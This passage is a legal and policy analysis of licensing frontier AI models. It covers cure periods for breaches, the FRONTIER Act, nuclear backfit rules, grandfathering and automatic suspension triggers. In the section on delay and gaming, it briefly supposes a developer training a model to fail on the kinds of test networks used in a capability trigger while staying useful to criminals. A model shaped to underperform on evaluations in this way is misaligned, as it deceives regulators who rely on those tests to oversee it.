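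The exception for public safety could be much wider. Almost every condition in a frontier AI license would have a safety purpose, so a regulator could claim the exception each time and never give the licensee a second chance. The word "requires" suggests a narrower reading, under which the regulator can skip the warning only if waiting would be dangerous. ATF can rely on its exceptions only if an official alleges them in the notice. An AI statute could go further and make the regulator explain in writing what might happen during the wait.

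### Grading a breach

Section 558(c) does not specify how serious a breach must be. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission grades violations on four severity levels, with Level I the most serious. Under its enforcement policy, it considers a violation's actual and potential consequences, its effect on the Commission's ability to oversee the licensee, and whether it was willful. The Commission can record a Level IV violation without a formal citation if the licensee has dealt with the fault properly and did not act willfully.

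The consequences of a breach depend partly on luck. If two developers each leave their monitoring off for nine days and criminals happen to exploit only one of the models, the breaches are equally bad. The regulator has more urgent work to do where the model was exploited, because there are victims to warn and an attack to trace. But it should demand the same repair from both developers, since the other developer's customers were just as exposed.

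A breach that looks administrative can be serious because it weakens oversight. Deleting a log hurts nobody directly, but it may prevent the regulator from finding out whether anything worse happened.

A breach of an AI license could count as material if it removed something the regulator relied on when granting the license. By that standard, a missed test is material if the safety argument depended on regular testing, but an out-of-date telephone number on a form is material only if the regulator needed to call it during an emergency.

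### The cure clause in the FRONTIER Act

The cure clause in the FRONTIER Act applies to dangers rather than breaches. Under the July U.S. House text, the Secretary of Commerce must give a developer notice and an opportunity "to cure and to be heard" before issuing a provisional order. If the risk is too imminent for that, the Secretary can act at once, but must justify doing so in writing and promptly offer the opportunity to cure afterward.

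Stopping the activity before allowing a cure suits AI better than the usual sequence, because a dangerous model can do a lot of harm in a month. But the bill doesn't define a cure or set a period for one. The developer would have to rely on the corrective action described in the order, and the Secretary may issue an order even if no corrective action exists.

The bill also handles failed cures awkwardly. Suppose a developer repairs a filter, the Secretary rescinds the provisional order, and the filter breaks again a month later. The Secretary cannot move straight to a final order, because that requires a provisional order to be in effect. A second provisional order against substantially similar activity requires "materially different" facts. The government would probably win by arguing that the failed repair is a new fact, but the developer could answer that the Secretary already knew about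 the danger. Buckingham, by contrast, was not entitled to another warning, because his later violations were similar to the earlier ones.

The bill punishes ordinary breaches of its reporting and framework duties with daily fines and has no cure clause for them. The fines encourage developers to repair a breach quickly but do not require anyone to check that the repair works. A developer that disobeys an emergency order faces up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully disobeys one faces up to 10 years in prison.

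The bill's grounds for revoking an outside evaluator's license treat materiality inconsistently. One applies if an evaluator departs from its plan in a way that "materially impairs" its work. Another applies if it has "failed to comply with its obligations", whether or not the failure is material. Read literally, the second would require the Commerce Department to revoke the license of an evaluator that filed a seven-day report one day late. Section 558(c) would probably give the evaluator a chance to comply first, and the department could narrow the ground by regulation, but it would be simpler for the bill to require materiality in every ground.

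### Four breaches

The table applies these ideas to a license that covers both sales and internal use. The suggested cure periods depend mainly on how long a licensee acting in good faith would need to fix the breach.

| Breach | Material? | Curable? | Period | Proof of cure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report filed two days late | Usually not, unless the delay hid something or kept the regulator from acting | Yes, for future reports | 10 working days | A complete report, and a surprise drill finished on time |
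| Misuse monitoring offline for nine days | Yes, if the safety submission relied on it | Fully only if the developer kept the logs | 24 hours to restore it or stop the service; 14 days to review the logs | Planted test requests set off the alarm; the regulator checks a sample of the log review |
| Unapproved internal deployment | Yes | Sometimes, if it was accidental and brief | None for the use, which must stop at once; 30 days to account for it | Access records, and a list of what the model produced or changed |
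| Stolen weights | Yes, if security fell below what the license required | The security can be repaired, but the theft cannot be undone | None before a restriction; 72 hours to secure the remaining copies | Outside specialists fail to repeat the theft; a new safety argument assumes that criminals have the model |

A licensee that files a report two days late cannot undo the delay, but section 558(c) concerns whether it complies from now on. The FRONTIER Act would count the same lapse as two days of violation and allow a fine of up to $2 million. That seems harsh if the delay was a clerical error, but lenient if the company used the two days to delete evidence.

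The monitoring failure is harder to cure. If the model handles 2 million requests a day and the monitor normally flags one in 100,000, it would have flagged about 180 of the 18 million requests made during the outage. If the developer kept the logs, it can run the monitor on all 18 million now, close the accounts involved and warn anyone who was attacked. Otherwise, nobody will know what the 180 requests were. The cure period also has to be shorter than the time the developer keeps its logs, or the evidence could disappear before the period ends.

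If a contractor caused the outage, the developer would probably still be responsible. In *Perkins v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that the Forest Service could attribute a breach by an Arizona rancher's son to her. The agency had canceled her permit partly because his cattle stayed on federal land too long. She had arranged for his herd to graze under her permit and had told the agency that he would have no say in decisions. The ruling is not binding precedent, and the judges also relied on the family relationship. But a developer that hires a firm to run its monitoring but keeps control of the decisions would be in a similar position.

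An unapproved internal deployment will often be willful, since somebody usually decides to start using a model, and a developer has no right to cure a willful breach. The exception would be an engineer who connects an internal tool to the wrong checkpoint by mistake. Even then, switching the model off may not be enough, because it may have written code that the developer still runs or produced data that the developer used to train another model. The developer should have to trace and check that work.

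### Breaches that cannot be cured

An owner whose cattle enter a pasture that the Forest Service has closed for a season can remove them within days, but by then they have eaten the grass. A Forest Service official quoted in the Buckingham decision wrote that unauthorized grazing essentially eliminates the benefits of a season's rest. The law still treats removal as compliance because the grass will grow back.

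A developer cannot undo the theft of its model weights, or its own publication of weights that its license required it to keep private. Even if it complies with every condition from the next day onward, the danger that the breached condition was meant to prevent continues.

A developer whose model weights are stolen has not necessarily breached its license. The license would require a certain level of security, and a hostile government might defeat security that meets the requirement. The regulator should first find out whether the developer had the required protections in place. If it did, the theft may be a reason to reexamine the license, but a cure period would serve no purpose because there is no breach to correct.

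An incurable breach does not always justify revocation either. Revoking the license would not retrieve stolen weights, and it might take the model away from the security teams that need it to defend against the thieves. The regulator might instead stop the developer from training a more capable model until it has repaired its security. The law should let the regulator act without waiting for a cure and choose which measure to use.

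### Repeated breaches

Suppose a developer's monitoring fails four times in a year, and the developer restores it within 24 hours each time. Each repair meets the 24-hour deadline, and the outages total at most four days, less than half of the nine in the table. But the pattern is more worrying than a single outage, because the developer has told the regulator four times that it had fixed the problem, and if the failures share a cause, none of the repairs fixed it.

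The Forest Service generally treats noncompliance as cumulative. Under its handbook, officials should consider recent breaches from earlier seasons. Total cancellation for a first offense is seldom justified unless the violation is flagrant and willful. By November 2005, Buckingham had received ten letters about noncompliance, three suspensions and two partial cancellations, and Judge Smith thought the agency had shown exceptional restraint.

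The handbook allows a breach to be treated as a repeat only if it violates the same term or a closely related one, and calls for a new notice when a permit holder breaks a different term. A developer with 30 conditions could in theory receive 30 warnings before any breach counted as a repeat. The regulator could instead count breaches by cause. A failed monitor, a late incident report and a missing log violate three conditions, but all three could result from the developer halving its safety staff.

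A license also has to settle whether the record of breaches belongs to the developer or to each license. Buckingham argued that the Forest Service had cleared his earlier breaches by giving him a new permit in 2005. The court disagreed because that permit was only a reduced version of the old one, issued as a penalty for those breaches. It did not have to decide whether an entirely new permit would have cleared them. AI developers release new models every few months, so if each model had its own license and its own record, few developers would ever reach a second offense. The record should follow the developer, perhaps for three years, and breaches the developer found and reported itself should count for less.

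### Promises a developer can rewrite

Most large developers have published a safety framework, which sets out the tests they will run and the safeguards they will use as their models improve. A regulator could save time by making compliance with that framework a license condition, but the developer can edit the framework.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If a license granted in January had simply required Anthropic to follow its published policy, the condition would have weakened in February without any decision by the regulator.

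The FRONTIER Act has this weakness because a large developer must comply with its own framework but can make a material change to it first and publish a justification up to 30 days later. A developer that had promised to stop selling a model that broke into more than 25 percent of test networks could raise the figure to 40 percent on Monday and report a score of 31 percent on Tuesday without breaching its framework. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would limit how far a developer could weaken its own. The bill also requires a yearly audit, but the auditor would check compliance with the framework, so a developer could pass by promising less.

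Holding the developer to the version in force when the license was granted would close this gap, since the regulator relied on that version. But it would also delay improvements. Version 3.0 removed the pledge but introduced safety roadmaps and risk reports, which a license tied to the January text would not have required. Developers might also respond by writing vaguer frameworks, with sentences that begin "we may consider". A regulator can refuse to license a developer whose promises are too vague to enforce, which is an advantage over a law that only requires publication.

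A better approach is to copy the promises that the regulator relied on into the license as numbered conditions, and let the developer revise the rest. The developer could strengthen a condition at any time but would need approval to weaken one, which the regulator would have perhaps 30 days to grant or refuse. When a revision strengthens some promises and weakens others, as Anthropic's did, the developer should have to list each weakened promise separately, so that the regulator knows what it is giving up if it accepts. A later amendment should never cure an earlier breach. If the monitoring was off in March, removing the monitoring promise in April would not excuse the breach. Changes that the regulator imposes raise separate questions.

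A company that keeps its own pledge to pause may lose customers to a rival that carries on. A regulator could put the same pause condition in every license so that no domestic competitor would gain from a pause, though foreign developers outside its reach still might.

### Whether the first breach is free

One reason to let a developer cure a breach is that suspension can be disproportionate. It can cut off hospitals and software companies over a fault that the developer could fix by the next morning. A right to cure also encourages cooperation, because a developer that discovers its monitoring has failed is more likely to tell the regulator if the usual response is a deadline for repairs.

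The objection to a right to cure is that a developer can ignore a condition until someone notices. Suppose a quarterly test costs $2 million and the regulator has a 50 percent chance of noticing that the developer skipped it. If the only consequence is having to run the test late, skipping it has an expected cost of $1 million. Adding a fine of *F* million dollars raises that to 0.5 × (2 + *F*) million, which exceeds the cost of the test once the fine is above $2 million. The regulator can impose such a fine without affecting the right to cure, because section 558(c) protects only the license. A developer that skipped the test on purpose would also have no right to cure, because its breach was willful, though the regulator would have to prove intent.

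Delay is the more serious objection. Mark and Scher (2025) warn of a mismatch between bureaucratic timelines and the pace of AI in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal risks of AI approval rules. The Ninth Circuit decided the Arizona grazing case in April 2026, five years after the breach and almost four months after the permit would have expired anyway. If a developer had 30 days to answer a notice and then 60 days to comply, it could sell a model with a six-month life for half that time before the regulator opened proceedings.

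Short cure periods solve part of this problem. Buckingham had two days to move his cattle, which suggests that courts will accept short periods where the repair is simple. For longer repairs, the regulator needs to restrict the model in the meantime. Section 558(c) makes this difficult because it covers suspensions as well as revocations, so the regulator would have to invoke the safety exception each time. Congress could avoid this by expressly letting an AI regulator restrict first and allow the cure afterward, as in the FRONTIER Act, and by reserving the full notice period for revocation.

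A license could also define more precisely what it permits. Mark and Scher do not expect due process to be much of an obstacle to AI approval rules, but they advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. For example, a license might permit sales only while the monitoring works. If the monitoring failed, the developer would have no permission to sell until it was restored, and the regulator could argue that no suspension had taken place. A court might see this as a way around section 558(c), particularly if the condition were minor or the developer had no way of knowing that the monitoring had stopped.

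## New requirements for existing licensees: the record of other regulators

A developer can meet every condition of its license and still fall short of what a regulator would now consider safe. If somebody discovers a new way to steal model weights, security that satisfied the regulator in January could look weak by June, even though the developer has hidden nothing and has not changed its model. Unlike a new test result about one model, such a discovery can affect every licensee at once.

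Section 187 of the Atomic Energy Act makes every reactor license subject to later rules, so the government may impose new requirements on existing licensees. A licensee that ignores a new requirement violates a rule or an order, and the NRC's regulations allow it to revoke, suspend or modify a license for cause. The licensee's best chance is therefore to contest the requirement before it takes effect, and the NRC has spent more than fifty years working out how to handle such challenges.

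### The backfit rule, step by step

A backfit is a new or changed safety requirement for something the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has already approved. Section 50.109 of title 10 of the federal regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Backfitting*, governs backfits. It covers changes to a plant's equipment or design and to the procedures and organization needed to run it. A change counts as a backfit only if it results from a new or amended regulation, or from a new staff interpretation of an existing one.

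A regulator can raise its demands through staff interpretations, without writing a rule. GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined disputes between the NRC and utilities over what counted as backfitting. It concluded that utilities should not have to meet a new staff position unless a designated official imposed it based on a documented analysis. An AI regulator could apply the same informal pressure. Officials reportedly asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 before they issued any order, and a backfit rule would have required them to put their reasons in writing.

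The NRC's decision has five steps:

1. Decide whether the demand is a backfit.
2. Check whether an exception applies.
3. If none does, prepare a "systematic and documented analysis". Its nine factors include the change in public risk, the cost of installation and downtime, the added complexity, the plant's age and the burden on the NRC itself.
4. Decide whether the change would substantially increase the overall protection of public health and safety, or of national security.
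5. Decide whether that increase justifies the direct and indirect costs for the plant.

If a requirement fails at the fourth or fifth step, the NRC cannot impose it, even if it would make the reactor slightly safer. The rule does not define "substantial increase" or put a dollar value on protection, so both steps leave room for judgment.

The exceptions fall into two groups. The compliance exception covers changes that make a plant comply with its license, the NRC's rules and orders, or the licensee's own written commitments. Under a similar AI rule, a developer could not use the cost test to avoid keeping a promise in its published safety framework, at least until it rewrote the framework.

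The other group concerns adequate protection, the level of safety that the Act requires of every plant. The NRC can order any change needed to reach that level, or redefine the level, without meeting the cost test. It must document its reasons, but in an emergency it can do so after acting.

When more than one method would meet a requirement, the licensee ordinarily chooses which to use. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to prescribe a method, it may consider cost in choosing among those that would meet the requirement.

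### Cost and adequate protection

The NRC's first backfit rule, from 1970, required a substantial gain in safety but did not mention cost. The presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found that the rule had not made the NRC systematically consider whether older plants needed improvement. The NRC's own reform task force also criticized the rule in a later report, complaining that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and might sometimes have made plants less safe. In 1985 the NRC added the cost test.

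The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, arguing that the NRC could never consider cost when it ordered a backfit. In the D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), Judge Abner Mikva rejected that argument but still struck down the rule. He read the Act as requiring the NRC to ensure adequate protection whatever the cost, while allowing it to weigh costs against benefits when it orders further improvements.

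His main reason was that the clause on adequate protection refers only to health and safety, whereas Congress had expressly required cost-benefit analysis in other laws. He also relied on a 1961 Supreme Court case about a company that had begun building a reactor before the government found that the reactor would be safe to operate. The Court warned that the company was proceeding at its own risk and might lose all its money. Past investment could not count in favor of an operating license.

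The 1985 rule failed because of how the NRC explained it. The agency accepted that a licensee could not cite cost as a reason not to meet an existing safety standard, but it wanted to weigh costs when deciding whether to raise the standard. Mikva held that cost was irrelevant to both questions. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988, and the D.C. Circuit found the new version valid on its face in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

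One weakness of the 1987 decision is that it leaves the NRC to decide how much risk is acceptable, since adequate protection does not mean zero risk. An agency worried about cost could require less protection without admitting why. The court was also interpreting a single statute, so Congress could write a different test for AI.

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act uses a different test, which weighs a model's catastrophic risk against its benefits. Under that test, a very useful model could lawfully be more dangerous than a less useful one. The nuclear regulators rejected this approach in 1973, reasoning in a passage Mikva quoted that needing a plant does not make it safer. The bill's approach may suit a model that defends hospitals against hackers, but it would make new safety requirements harder to impose on the most popular models, because their benefits are largest.

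### The orders after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. US licensees had not broken any rules, but the accident changed what regulators knew about losing power at several reactors at once. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission judged that American plants could keep running while it worked out what to change.

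The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued three orders on 12 March 2012. The first required every plant to have equipment and plans for keeping its reactors and spent fuel cool through a long loss of power. The second required reliable vents on boiling-water reactors with containment designs like those at Fukushima. The third required better gauges for the water level in spent fuel pools.

The NRC imposed the first two orders as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to justify their cost. It considered the gauges a significant improvement, but it neither classified them as necessary for adequate protection nor completed the cost analysis. Instead, it exempted the order requiring them from the backfit rule. In June 2013 it replaced the order on vents with a stricter one, which also required the vents to work after the reactor core had been damaged. It justified that addition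 as a substantial improvement worth the cost.

The gauges are an awkward precedent because a test that the regulator can waive gives licensees limited protection. An AI statute should specify when, if ever, the regulator may waive the test.

The largest difference between this case and AI is timing. The NRC issued its orders in 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, and gave plants until the end of 2016 at the latest to comply. That schedule was reasonable for equipment in plants that would run for decades, but a frontier developer would probably have replaced its model several times in the almost six years between the accident and the final deadline.

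### Whether the test changed in 2025 and 2026

Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. As of 17 July 2026, the backfit test was still in force and required both a substantial increase in protection and a justified cost. The NRC had last amended the test in July 2024.

The NRC's *Commercial Non-Power Production or Utilization Facilities* (2026), published in January, extends the rule's protection to commercial nuclear facilities that do not generate power, such as a proposed plant for making medical isotopes, but not to non-commercial research reactors. An AI law would need a similar boundary, since a university with a licensed model may be less able than a large company to meet a new requirement.

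A much larger NRC proposal followed in July. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would amend eight parts of the regulations. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC could no longer order changes to a certified reactor design just to make plants more alike. Changes during construction would be harder to justify, but safety would remain a reason for them.

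The executive order also called for replacing qualitative safety tests with fixed, data-based thresholds. If the NRC used such thresholds to define adequate protection, fewer backfits might qualify for the exception, even if the wording of the backfit rule stayed the same. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists 26 February 2027 as the expected date for the final version of the July proposal.

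The NRC has also been removing requirements. In 2026 it moved to end a 2009 rule on assessing the impact of an aircraft crash. An NRC official told Nuclear News that the agency had adopted the rule as an enhancement, not as something necessary for adequate protection (*NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule*, 2026). How a regulator classifies a requirement can therefore matter years later, when someone wants to repeal it.

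### Old power plants under the Clean Air Act

Congress took a different approach to air pollution. The Clean Air Act of 1970 and its 1977 amendments set strict federal standards for new power plants and for old ones whose owners made major modifications. Other old plants mostly faced looser state rules. Their owners had invested under the old law, and Congress expected the plants to close eventually.

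Many older fossil-fuel generating units ran for decades. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that units dating from 1978 or earlier produced 45 percent of the country's fossil-fuel electricity in 2010, but 75 percent of the sulfur dioxide and 64 percent of the nitrogen oxides from all fossil-fuel units. They released about 3.6 times as much sulfur dioxide as newer units for the same amount of electricity.

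These figures do not measure how many old units would have closed without the exemption. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue tried to isolate the effect in *Differential Environmental Regulation* (1993), using data from 44 electric utilities between 1969 and 1983. They found that the regulation increased the average age of the plants, but that the greater age had no statistically significant effect on emissions. Many of the exempt plants were still fairly young in 1983, so the study cannot rule out a larger effect later. The claim that exemptions prolong the use of old equipment is better supported than any estimate of the resulting pollution.

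Developers would probably retire exempt AI models sooner, because customers want better ones. But an exemption could slow this turnover if new models had to refuse borderline hacking requests and exempt ones did not, since some customers would stay with an old model for its weaker safeguards. Its developer could also add new scaffolding to keep it competitive.

A second problem is that owners of old plants have a reason not to upgrade them if a major upgrade would end their exemption. Similarly, an AI developer might postpone a useful security update if regulators could treat it as a modification that ends the model's exemption. An exemption should therefore continue after changes that only make a model safer.

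### Transition dates in the EU's AI Act

Article 111 of the EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. Models released after 2 August 2025 had to comply from the start. Two nearly identical models, one released in July 2025 and the other in August, could therefore have deadlines two years apart.

A two-year transition lasts longer than many models stay near the frontier. If a provider withdraws its older models before August 2027, it never has to bring them into compliance. The deadline matters more for old models that remain in use because they are cheap or because companies have built products around them.

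Article 111 is more lenient for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software used to screen job applicants. If a system is already on the market when the rules for its category begin to apply, the provider generally has to comply only if the system's design later changes significantly. This resembles the Clean Air Act's treatment of old power plants, and it could likewise discourage providers from redesigning their systems.

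The code of practice for general-purpose models can change faster than the EU AI Act. Under Article 56, the AI Office is to encourage review and adaptation of the code, particularly as technical standards emerge. But the code is voluntary, so a provider can decline to sign a stricter version and show the Commission that it meets its legal duties in another way. The code is therefore a poor way to impose a new requirement on a provider that objects.

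Developers do much of the updating themselves. CSIS found that a duty to maintain and regularly update a safety framework recurs across the American and international texts it compared. This lets a careful developer respond to new knowledge within days, but unless the regulator can set a minimum, a careless one can review its framework every year and decide that nothing needs to change.

### The updating clauses in the FRONTIER Act

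Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary of Commerce would set the minimum standard for large developers' frameworks within 180 days of enactment, review it at least once a year and update it as necessary. A developer's framework must apply to all its frontier models, including those already on the market. The bill does not require the government to show that a stricter minimum would substantially improve safety or justify its cost.

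It is less clear how much the minimum could require. A framework must include information on how a developer secures its weights. The Under Secretary could read this as a power to require a certain level of security, while a developer could reply that it only has to describe the security it has. If the Under Secretary's reading prevailed, the yearly review could lead to something like a backfit; otherwise it could lead only to a more detailed document.

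The Under Secretary would have to follow the ordinary federal rulemaking procedure, which normally includes public comment. If the final rule took eight months, a model released on the day the rule was proposed might be close to retirement when the rule began to apply. Agencies can skip the comment period for good cause, but courts may ask them to defend that choice.

A separate clause requires the Under Secretary to review, at least every two years, the thresholds that determine which models and developers the bill covers. The Under Secretary can only raise these thresholds. A change cannot take effect until 180 days after its final publication, and it applies only to obligations that arise from then on. Because raising a threshold removes duties, the clause mainly prevents developers that are no longer covered from escaping obligations they already had, rather than protecting existing developers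 from new ones.

The Under Secretary's power to raise the computing threshold but not lower it is hard to reconcile with the bill's criteria. Under those criteria, the Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with less computation, which would be a reason to lower the threshold. If a model below the threshold turned out to be dangerous, the government could not bring it under the bill by rule and would have to ask Congress for an amendment.

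### One security standard and three licensed models

Suppose thieves steal a software company's files through a weakness in server equipment that AI developers also use. The regulator proposes that every licensee move its weights to more isolated servers. Three developers, each with one licensed model, have followed the old security standard exactly.

The demand counts as a backfit because it changes the developers' obligations after the regulator has licensed their models. All the numbers in the table are invented. The chance of theft covers the time each model has left in service, and the harm is the average loss if thieves obtain the model.

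| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous ability | Advanced hacking | Simple hacking | Help with making a pathogen |
| Time left in service | 12 months | 3 months | 12 months |
| Chance of theft, old servers | 4% | 1% | 2% |
| Chance of theft, new servers | 1% | 0.25% | 1% |
| Harm if stolen | $20 billion | $2 billion | $30 billion |
| Expected harm avoided | $600 million | $15 million | $300 million |
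| Cost of moving | $150 million | $60 million | $400 million |
| Result | Required; the benefit justifies the cost | Not required | Required for adequate protection |

Model A passes easily, assuming the regulator considers a three-point fall in the chance of theft substantial. Model B fails the cost test. Its developer plans to withdraw it soon, and the calculation assumes the developer will then store the weights offline. If the weights stayed on a connected server, the risk of theft would continue after withdrawal.

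Model C would also fail the cost test. But if the regulator decided that no model able to help make a pathogen may have a yearly chance of theft above 1 percent, the cost would be irrelevant, because the old servers do not meet that limit. The developer could meet it another way, such as by keeping the weights offline and giving up sales.

Under the 1987 decision, the NRC must enforce adequate protection "notwithstanding any pleas of poverty". An AI regulator following that approach would suspend the license of Model C's developer even if the developer could afford neither the new servers nor the loss of sales. The order would have to cover both sales and storage of the weights on connected servers, because thieves could still reach the weights if only sales stopped.

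The result for Model A depends on the harm from a theft, which nobody can measure well. If that harm were below $5 billion instead of $20 billion, moving the model would cost more than the expected benefit. A regulator should publish the range of estimates for which its decision holds. It should also be wary of using the adequate-protection exception merely because the cost analysis is uncertain.

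Delay can also change the result, so a developer could defeat a justified requirement by arguing about it for long enough. Each month on the new servers avoids about $50 million of expected harm from Model A. If the analysis, appeals and construction took nine months, only three months of service would remain, and the benefit would fall to $150 million, equal to the cost.

The calculation may also be too narrow, because the backfit rule compares costs and benefits for one plant, while secure servers can protect one model after another. Suppose Model B's successor used the new servers for a year, with the same yearly chance of theft and the same harm as Model B. That would avoid another $60 million of expected harm. The total benefit would then be $75 million, which exceeds the move's $60 million cost, so the move would pass. For security and other shared systems, an AI regulator should weigh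 a requirement's costs and benefits for the developer as a whole.

### Investors' reliance and the pace of AI

Investors have a reasonable complaint when the rules change after they have spent their money. They may have accepted a lower return because a license seemed to make the project safe, and if it didn't, they'll want a higher return next time. A new requirement can also favor rich, established developers, who might welcome an expensive security standard that smaller rivals can't meet.

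The complaint is strongest for something like a reactor, which takes years to pay for itself and can't be moved or used for much else. A frontier model may earn most of its revenue within a year or so of release, so there is less time for a new requirement to disrupt that revenue, and the developer can plan the next model around the new rules. Data centers are an exception. Requiring physical changes to a computing cluster would disrupt a much longer investment, so nuclear experience is a better guide in that case.

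Short model lives also weaken the case for applying new requirements to old models, because the next model may be only a few months away. But a model is often most capable relative to its rivals and to existing defenses during those months. Theft is also permanent, so a stolen model can remain dangerous for years after its owner retires it.

For AI, it seems worth keeping the distinction between adequate protection and further improvement, the requirement for written reasons, and the licensee's choice of method. None of these depends on how long the licensed reactor or model lasts. The nuclear timetable does not carry over. Engineers can also estimate the risk from a familiar reactor part more confidently than they can estimate how much a new server design would protect a model's weights, because there are few recorded thefts to learn from.

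An AI statute could set short deadlines for both the analysis and compliance. For example, the regulator might have 30 days to finish the analysis and developers another 30 to comply with a software change, with more time for construction. If the regulator believed current security was inadequate, it could restrict the model during that period. A developer might avoid the requirement by committing to withdraw the model within 60 days and store its weights offline. If it later decided to keep selling the model, it would have to meet the new standard first.

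## Automatic triggers or regulator discretion: theory and the banking record

If a regulator confirms that a model breaks into more test networks than its license allows, the law can either require the regulator to suspend the license or leave the decision to officials. An automatic trigger helps if officials tend to act late, but does harm if it measures the wrong thing. Economists have a theory of when each approach works better, and American bank regulators have operated under automatic triggers since 1992.

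### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a duty to drive safely is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) distinguishes the two by timing, since lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, and a court or an official gives a standard its content afterward. A trigger that suspends any model scoring above 25 percent on a given test is a rule, and a power to suspend "unsafe" models is a standard.

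Rules usually take more work to write than standards, because someone has to study the danger and set a threshold in advance. They take less work to apply, because under a standard the developer, its lawyers and the regulator must work out what the law means each time. A rule is therefore the better choice when the law will apply often.

Suppose a trigger costs $20 million to write and $100,000 to apply in each case, while a standard costs $2 million to write and $1 million to apply. The trigger costs $18 million more at the start but saves $900,000 per case, so it becomes cheaper after 20 cases. With only a handful of frontier developers, a regulator might not handle 20 suspension cases before the trigger became obsolete and needed replacing.

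But a developer's decisions about whether to release a model or keep selling it also count as cases, along with suspensions, because the developer must apply the law to make them. Five developers each making ten such decisions a year would reach 20 in about five months. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out what it requires of them.

He also separates this choice from the choice between simple and complex laws. A trigger could set one limit for public sale and another for vetted customers, so the complaint that a single number is too crude does not rule out triggers in general. A more detailed trigger takes more work to write, though, and its drafters still can't allow for facts that nobody knows yet.

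### The probability that justifies a suspension

A regulator that suspects a danger can err by leaving a dangerous model on sale or by suspending a safe one. Let *p* be the probability of a real danger, *H* the harm that a suspension would prevent if the danger is real, and *S* the harm that a mistaken suspension would do to customers and the developer.

Leaving the model on sale has an expected cost of *pH*, and suspending it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*S*. The regulator should suspend when

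*pH* > (1 − *p*)*S*.

Adding *pS* to both sides gives *p*(*S* + *H*) > *S*, so the threshold is

*p* > *S*/(*S* + *H*).

If suspending a dangerous model would avoid $1 billion of harm and a mistaken suspension would cost $50 million, the regulator should suspend when it believes the probability that the model is dangerous is above 50/1,050, or about 4.8 percent. It should therefore suspend even some models that it believes are very probably safe. The table shows how the threshold changes.

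| Harm avoided | Mistake costs $5 million | Mistake costs $50 million | Mistake costs $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 4.8% | 33% | 83% |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | 4.8% | 33% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.8% |

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, which is why 4.8 percent appears three times. The table also gives a reason to use narrower measures. If restricting the model to vetted customers avoided the same harm, but a mistaken restriction cost only $5 million, the regulator could act at about a tenth of the probability.

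An automatic trigger applies this calculation in advance to every model it covers. Suppose a regulator licenses 200 models over several years, of which 10 are dangerous, and the trigger catches 8 of those 10 along with 19 of the 190 safe ones. About 30 percent of the 27 suspended models are dangerous, which is above the 4.8 percent threshold. The trigger avoids $8 billion of harm at a cost of $950 million, even though most of its suspensions are mistakes. If each mistake cost $500 million, the 19 mistakes would cost $9.5 billion, more than the harm avoided.

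### What the formula leaves out

Customers lose their service during a suspension even when the danger is real. If that loss has not already been subtracted from *H*, the threshold becomes *S*/*H*. The threshold stays at about 5 percent in the main example, but it rises from 33 to 50 percent when only $100 million of harm is at stake.

The formula also treats the decision as final. Suppose the $50 million is the cost of a six-month suspension and the probability of danger is 10 percent. The expected cost is then $100 million for doing nothing and $45 million for a six-month suspension. But if an accurate test takes only a week, the regulator could halt the model for that week and extend the halt only if the test confirmed the danger. A mistaken one-week halt costs about $2 million, so the expected cost falls to under $2 million plus the price of the test. Real tests are less reliable, and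 some customers might never return, but a short halt often has a lower expected cost than either option in the formula.

There is no agreed dollar figure for the harm from an engineered pandemic. If *H* were $1 trillion, a probability of 0.005 percent would justify the $50 million suspension. No one can estimate the danger of a new model that precisely. Taken literally, the formula would let a regulator suspend almost anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. A statute could prevent this by requiring a documented test or incident before the regulator acts, however large the possible harm.

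### Delay and gaming

Officials may give less weight to the harm from a delayed suspension than to the cost of a mistaken one, because a mistaken suspension angers customers immediately, while a delayed one often has no visible result. If an official counts the full cost of a mistaken suspension but only a tenth of the harm avoided, the probability of danger that triggers a suspension in the main example rises from 4.8 to 33 percent, seven times the level that would justify it.

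This bias can reverse after a disaster, when officials fear blame for the next one. Officials with discretion can also act quickly, as when the Commerce Department halted Fable 5 three days after its launch.

A trigger removes the official's bias, but the developer then knows exactly which number to avoid. A developer whose model scores 26 percent against a limit of 25 could train it to fail on the kinds of networks used in the test, without making it less useful to a criminal. Developers can also exploit a standard, because they know more than the regulator about what a suspension would cost. A developer that persuaded officials it would cost $500 million instead of $50 million would raise the threshold to 33 percent.

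### Rules that rest on poor proxies

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, examines how precise rules go wrong. Lawmakers often cannot write their purpose directly into a rule, so they use a proxy that is easier to measure. The rule fails if the proxy does not serve that purpose, either because it was drafted carelessly or because the technology has changed.

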